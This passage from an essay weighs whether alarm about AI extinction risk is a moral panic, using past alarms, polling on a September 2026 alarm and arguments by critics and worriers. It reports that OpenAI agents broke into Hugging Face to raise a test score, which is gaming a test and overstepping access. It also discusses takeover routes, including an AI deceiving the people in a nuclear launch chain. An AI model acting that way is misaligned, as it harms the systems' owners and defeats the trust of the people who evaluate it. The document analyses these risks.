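### Labels that came too early or too late

Scholars' judgements have changed with events. The original article in Reason shows that the specialists who declined in early 2002 to call the reaction to 11 September a moral panic disagreed a little more than Garland's account suggests. Jenkins saw no disproportionate fear and said that "we may not be as frightened as we should be". The sociologist Joel Best thought any panic was in the round-the-clock television coverage, not among the public. Goode recognised several features of a classic panic, including a scapegoated minority and thousands of bogus anthrax reports. But he was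 unsure whether the fear was exaggerated, and he thought another attack was almost certain.

Within a few years others were less hesitant to call the response a moral panic. Garland's examples include a 2004 article by Dawn Rothe and Stephen Muzzatti and Mueller's 2006 book *Overblown*. These writers were judging the same public behaviour from 2001, but by 2006 the United States had gone without another attack of comparable size, although bombs had killed more than 190 people in Madrid and 52 in London. They had better evidence about the threat, but they couldn't know how many attacks the response had prevented. A list of moral panics compiled in 2006 might well have included the response, which a list from 2002 would have left out.

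Some commentators called fear of the coronavirus excessive before its death toll was known. On 29 January 2020, a *BuzzFeed News* headline told readers to worry about the flu instead. A month later the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, an authority on how people misjudge risk, wrote in a Bloomberg column that many people were more frightened than they had any reason to be, though he conceded that nobody yet knew how large the threat was. By the end of the year the virus had killed about 350,000 Americans.

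These writers had the figures right. Flu had already killed thousands of Americans that winter, and the new virus had killed none. But they judged the reaction against the harm so far, which is a poor guide when the harm is doubling every few days. The record of past alarms also misled them. SARS had killed about 800 people in 2003, and the swine flu of 2009 was much milder than experts had feared. In 2007 the columnist Simon Jenkins had mocked the alarm over bird flu as "mad publicity disease", and the pandemic he doubted didn't arrive. Anyone who relied on this record in January 2020 would have expected another false alarm and would have been wrong about the most serious of these outbreaks.

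I could be accused of choosing this case for the same reason that others choose coffee.

One dismissal that went badly wrong doesn't show that dismissals usually go wrong. People also still disagree about whether governments overreacted to Covid, and the title of Lind (2026), *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, suggests that Lind saw the reaction as a panic.

The alarm over satanic ritual abuse deserved the label "moral panic". From 1983, parents, therapists and prosecutors in the United States, and later in Britain, came to believe that secret cults were torturing and murdering children. In Massachusetts, Gerald Amirault was still serving a sentence of 30 to 40 years in 2002, according to Reason. The children's testimony against him had featured robots, magic wands and a "bad clown", and no physical evidence supported the allegations. Kenneth Lanning, an FBI specialist who had at first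 tended to believe such stories, reported in 1992 that investigators had found no evidence of the cults. Two years later the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine reached a similar conclusion about 84 British cases.

Sceptics could establish this because the stories, unlike forecasts about AI, were about the past. Cults that had killed children on that scale would have left bodies, blood and missing persons, and the police looked for such evidence. The case also shows how much a base rate depends on what counts as one alarm. Garland contrasts the satanic stories with ordinary child abuse, which is real. A historian who records a single "child abuse panic" of the 1980s will get a different count from one who records a false alarm about cults and a warranted alarm about abuse.

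### Choosing what to compare AI with

The second premise, that AI concern resembles past alarms, depends on which alarms a critic chooses. Orben's cases mostly concern children's leisure, such as reading comic books. They are a reasonable comparison for fears about teenagers and chatbots, but a distant one for fears of human extinction.

Past alarms about the end of the world are a closer comparison to concern about AI. Before the first atomic test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it wouldn't. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. In both cases experts largely agreed that there was no danger and could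 explain why, whereas AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI.

As Luccioni and LaCroix point out, campaigners outside an industry usually lead a moral panic, whereas the chief executives and chief scientists of AI companies are among the main people warning of catastrophe. Luccioni and LaCroix see these warnings as marketing, but they might instead reflect how well these people know the technology. Past panics led by outsiders, such as bishops and newspaper editors, can't show which explanation is right.

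People who are worried about AI also cite a track record. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, contrasts a small group of experts, whose startling predictions have come true for ten years, with critics who have called AI a con and kept expecting it to stall. People who have repeatedly foreseen what AI would be able to do are worth listening to about what comes next. But their successful predictions were about AI's capabilities, and a person can be right about those and wrong about whether AI will kill everyone. Bregman also chose the successful group after seeing the results, as people who compile lists of past panics do with their examples.

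### What a fair sample would need

To get a trustworthy base rate, a researcher would have to choose alarms without knowing how they turned out. She could draw years at random from the past century, search each year's newspapers and parliamentary debates, and include every technology that people described as a grave danger. For each alarm, she would record what harm people predicted, when they expected it, how likely they thought it was, and what they expected if nobody acted.

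One group of assistants would then score how panic-like each alarm was, using only documents from the time. A separate group of specialists would judge the danger, and they would need to classify each alarm as true, false, still unsettled, or about a harm that people prevented. Keeping the groups apart would stop a scorer from finding an alarm hysterical because she knew it had come to nothing. This would be hard for famous cases, such as radio, because the scorers would already know the outcome.

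A sample of 150 past alarms could be enough for a rough estimate. If one alarm in ten is warranted, the sample should include about 15 warranted ones. That is enough to tell whether 20 or 70 per cent of warranted alarms look like panics, but not to distinguish 70 per cent from 90. The sample would contain no human extinctions, however, so anyone applying the result to an AI catastrophe would have to assume that warranted alarms about extinction look like panics as often as warranted alarms about smaller harms do.

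The resulting number would be a starting point. Suppose the sample supported the critic and put the initial chance that AI is a serious threat at 2.4 per cent. If somebody then produced evidence about AI itself that was ten times as likely to appear if the threat was serious as if it wasn't, the chance would rise to about 20 per cent.

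## Testing the claim that AI concern is a panic

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the fear of AI a moral panic in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He granted that a panic can form around a legitimate concern, but he held that panics are irrational by nature and inflate the concern they start from. That argument alone would have been circular, but he also gave a reason about AI itself, which was that software isn't alive and so has no goals and no wish to kill anyone. This reason is weak, because a chess program can beat people without being alive.

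In the *New York Times* in January 2024, the literary scholar Tyler Austin Harper described "extinction panics" as fears that take hold among powerful people in times of social upheaval, and compared the alarm about AI with a similar mood in the 1920s. The comparison may explain why such fears spread when they do, but it can't show whether they are right. Winston Churchill, one of the gloomy writers of the 1920s, wondered in 1924 whether a bomb no bigger than an orange might one day destroy a town. In 1945 an atomic bomb, though much larger than Churchill had imagined, destroyed Hiroshima.

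### The alarm of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were gambling with people's lives. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, replied that Coxon was correct about what people there believe. Forlini suggests that the public was more willing to listen than before because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face and people were already worried about jobs and data centres.

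On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies should slow down. Two days later President Trump responded to them on social media. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", and wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

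The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant, and 26 per cent called it moderate. These three groups make up the 63 per cent that appeared in headlines. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

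Landymore's headline overstates the poll, because a person can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it. "Moderate" is also vague. One respondent might use it for a 1 per cent chance and another for 30 per cent, and a critic would need to know which before calling either respondent's concern excessive. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous, because some respondents may have been almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to happen. Any who did expect it were far more pessimistic than most experts who have given an estimate, and a critic can fairly call their fear excessive, but they made up at most 17 per cent of the sample, not 63 per cent.

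### How well the episode fits the pattern

The education consultant José Picardo (2026), in *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic*, tests concern about AI against Stanley Cohen's model. He thinks that AI in schools has reached the stage where rules go beyond the evidence. But he admits that nobody yet knows the size of the harm, so his comparison with past panics leaves open whether concern about AI is excessive. He suggests that schools write policies about honesty, effort and who does the thinking, without naming products. A school could sensibly do this however harmful AI turns out to be.

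Concern is the easiest of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five features to establish for the September alarm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

It is less clear that the concern was volatile. Coxon's post spread very fast, but many people were pessimistic before it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June in which 27 per cent already thought that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, much the same as in March. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)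 reports a fast increase in concern. The worry had not gone away a month later. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll published in October in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

There was some consensus among the public, though how much depends on the question asked. In the *Politico* poll, 70 per cent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 per cent of Trump voters. In YouGov's poll, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious. Unlike in the case of mugging, there was no consensus among leaders. The heads of the leading AI companies were warning of a disaster, while the president was calling it a hoax.

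Hostility is the criterion for a moral panic that concern about AI meets least well. Picardo titles one section "A panic without a face", and the September alarm had no folk devil as obvious as the Mods and Rockers. The nearest candidates are the heads of AI companies, since 74 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they had little or no trust in them. But some of them were raising the alarm themselves.

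The public also wanted fairly mild measures. In the *Politico* poll, 48 per cent favoured a pause in development, so at least 15 per cent of respondents saw a moderate risk or worse but didn't favour a pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow development down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

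Jain's survey suggests that some people may even have been underreacting to AI. Only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. If they meant their answer about extinction, they were neglecting a risk they considered likely. More probably, many of them hadn't thought much about the answer. Either way, a critic who calls these people panicked has to explain why they were more concerned about other issues.

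### Labels and comparisons

Two days after the *Politico* poll came out, Josh Hammer's column *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) called the alarm a "baseless moral panic" and praised Trump for dismissing it. Hammer accepts that AI can do harm, for example by telling a troubled girl how to hurt herself, and that some regulation is necessary. But he supports his claim that the larger fear is baseless mainly with comparisons to the Salem witch trials and Covid-19, and he gives no reason to think that advanced AI couldn't cause a catastrophe.

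These comparisons support different conclusions. There were no witches in Salem, so any fear of them was excessive. Covid was real and killed a great many people, and Hammer objects to the lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates used against it. If the alarm about AI is "digital COVID", as he suggests, the danger might be real too, and the argument should be about how to respond. Hammer says an industry-wide shutdown would be "suicidal". This could be true even if the risk is high, but he would have to compare the harm a shutdown would do with the danger it was meant to prevent.

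Hammer also says that opinion has changed dramatically in less than a year. He cites a December 2025 poll in which Americans were split about evenly between favouring data centres, opposing them and having no strong view, and a more recent one in which 63 per cent think AI could destroy humanity. The two polls covered different subjects, so they can't show that opinion on either has changed. Someone might welcome a data centre for its tax revenue and still fear superintelligence.

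Trump himself compared concern about AI to concern about climate change, which he considers another hoax, and suggested that the same people were behind both. The comparison will persuade only readers who share his view of climate change, and the evidence is strongly against that view. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. This is inconsistent with calling the danger a hoax, since AI would then need no guardrail.

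In *Some of All Fears*, Andrew Sharp (2026) uses history better, because he looks at earlier predictions by the same people. In 2019, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company judged its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. It released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is a fair example of excessive caution, although OpenAI was mostly worried about spam and fake news, and the delay did very little harm.

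Sharp's other examples are weaker. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years, so the prediction hasn't failed yet. Sharp also cites Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe as a reason to discount his newer warning about the internet. This argument persuades only readers who already think the estimate is much too high, which is what Sharp is trying to show.

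### Why the makers are alarmed

Hammer and Picardo both remark that it is unusual for the people who develop a technology to be among the most frightened of it. Such developers may know something outsiders don't, or they may have something to gain.

Andreessen argued in 2023 that self-interest lies behind some calls to regulate AI, borrowing an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same bans because they closed legal competitors for the day. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulations that would keep smaller rivals out. Hammer suspects Elon Musk, who also called for a slowdown, of this motive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill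 all humans* (2026) that frightening talk attracts investors by making AI sound powerful. He believes that a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading companies richer.

The events of September only partly fit these explanations. Share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, according to ABC News, because a slower build-out would mean less demand for chips and construction materials. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how private investors reacted, but a successful advertisement would not have this effect. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, reports that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. If the company's warnings were meant to raise money, it would be giving up a good opportunity, unless it had other reasons to wait. Trump, who thinks the warnings are false, asked when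 the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His question counts against the idea that they are doing this for profit.

The bigger difficulty is that a profit motive is easy to find. A company that is ahead would benefit from a freeze that kept it there, and one that is behind would benefit from time to catch up. Opponents of a slowdown have motives too. Jensen Huang, who says the risks are overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. If people on every side stand to profit, pointing out a profit motive doesn't help us judge which position is correct.

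Private conversations would be better evidence of what executives believe. If they admitted to one another that the danger was invented, we would have good reason to ignore their warnings. But Coxon, in a passage that Marcus quotes, says that senior people often moderate their language in the press but that he has heard them express fear in private. This is one man's account, but Hubinger broadly confirmed it, and Marcus accepts that at least some of the companies believe in the danger. About half of the respondents in the *Politico* poll also thought the leaders were sincere, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing.

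People can be sincere and wrong. Sharp thinks that researchers in San Francisco live in an echo chamber. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now believe it. Marcus observes that technical skill doesn't give anyone broad knowledge of how the world works. Sincere error fits the evidence better than marketing does. It's also a good reason not to defer to these researchers, because someone who knows how to train a model may know nothing about epidemics, armies or power grids.

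Ball goes further and says that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. But he also mentions warnings from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom worked in the industry. Alan Turing said in 1951, when there was hardly an AI industry, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Ball fairly complains that journalists have asked too little about how Coxon and Hubinger could know what they claim to know. He says the real counter-argument is about framing, not probabilities. Yet the claim in his title, that AI won't kill us, is about probability, and distrusting the researchers isn't enough to support it.

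### Reasons that concern AI itself

Marcus offers one. He grants that superintelligence will presumably exist eventually, but he doesn't believe that machines want to take over or will want to any time soon. Even if they did, he says, someone would still have to explain how they would go on to kill every human being, and he has never seen anyone do it well. He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but finds the part about extinction unconvincing. He adds that these writers underestimate people and know very little about how wars work.

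The usual reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. That is true, but we know grandmasters beat beginners because they have done it thousands of times. We have no such record of wars between people and superintelligent machines, and armies need factories, fuel and transport, however clever their generals are. So Marcus is right to ask for more detail. His objection is stronger against the claim that AI will kill everyone than against the claim that humans will permanently lose control, because a machine could take permanent control without hunting down the last survivors.

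Marcus's headline claim is also only that AI won't kill everyone *by 2030*. Most forecasters, including many who are worried about the rest of the century, would agree that extinction by then is very unlikely. If Marcus is right, Coxon's deadline is much too early, but that is less reassuring to someone who fears a catastrophe by 2060.

Sharp goes through some of the possible routes to a catastrophe:

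- Nuclear war: launching a missile requires several people to act, and even Russia's automatic retaliation system reportedly needs a human to switch it on.
- Biological weapons: making one that could kill billions would be extremely difficult in practice.
- A collapse of the banks: most large institutions keep copies of their records disconnected from any network.
- Rogue agents: the damage from the Hugging Face attack was very limited, and Sharp doubts that such agents will ever have malicious designs of their own.

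These are much better arguments than the ones from Salem or Covid, because anyone could check them. The point about missiles is probably the strongest, though an AI might try to deceive the people involved instead of bypassing them. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. His case supports Sharp, since a person did stop the process, but it also shows that much can depend on one person's judgement. Disconnected copies would help a bank recover its records but wouldn't keep it open during an attack. Biological weapons are hard to make partly because expertise is scarce, and a more capable AI might supply it.

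The point about malice matters less than Sharp thinks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better test score, with no apparent malice, and people who fear a catastrophe mostly expect this kind of behaviour on a larger scale.

Sharp also complains that the fears are vague and unfalsifiable, so anyone who rules out one disaster is told about another. People who can't name a route to disaster that survives criticism should become less confident. But how much less depends on whether the routes Sharp has examined account for most of the danger, and neither side can list every way an AI smarter than people might cause harm.

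Lind draws the comparison with Covid in his headline, but his case against new AI laws doesn't depend on it. He argues that there is no "one" AI but many tools, in fields such as medicine, banking and defence, and that legislators can adapt existing laws to deal with each of them. This is sensible for many harms, since a banking regulator probably understands an unfair lending program better than a new AI agency would. It is less convincing for a catastrophe, because companies sell the same general-purpose model to hospitals, banks and armies, and a fault in it could appear in all of them at once. Lawsuits also come mostly after the damage, and they can't compensate anyone for an extinction or fully compensate for harm that exceeds everything a company owns.

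Lind finds support in an apparent agreement between Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan did point out that AI companies have no exemption from existing laws. But the post that Lind quotes goes on to say that officials "can and must" pursue any new efforts as well, so it isn't an argument that existing laws are enough.

### The same test for those who warn

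Coxon's best-known claim is about what AI researchers believe, not about AI itself. Forlini objects that he offered no proof. He didn't name a project that ought to stop, release emails showing that executives had ignored a danger, or propose a law. Readers could learn from his post that some well-informed people are afraid, but very little about why. He did give some reasons in a message that Garfinkle quotes, where he says that AI systems will soon be superhuman and able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources, and points to their recent progress in those areas. But the claim that drew 150 million views was that researchers are afraid, and their fear alone is weak evidence.

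Some of the people who took up the warning did so because of who gave it. Sharp mentions a podcast host who takes it very seriously because it comes from the people building the technology. This isn't circular, since builders may well know more than the rest of us. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and had presumably heard many of the same arguments. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to Ball. That is some evidence for the estimate, but a listener learns only that Hinton finds the number acceptable, not how he would arrive at it.

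Sharp takes the opposite of the host's view and thinks people should treat AI researchers as fringe activists who are often wrong. "Some people are just crazy," he writes. His rule has the same fault as the host's, because under both, how much to believe depends on who is speaking. Coxon's critics and defenders did something similar when they argued over whether he was a junior employee. Ball calls him one, and Marcus answers that Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Coxon's rank might affect how much he saw, but it doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

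None of the September warnings described here treats the public's fear as proof, and the better ones include reasons. In the reply that Marcus reproduces, Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. A critic could dispute that by producing a plan. Amodei argues for slowing down because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. His forecast about the internet also has a deadline, since its 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027. He said only that a swarm *could* take over by then, so a year without a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong. But testers could find out whether the agents of 2027 can break into well-defended networks and stay there. If the agents are nowhere near able to, people should give his next warning less weight.
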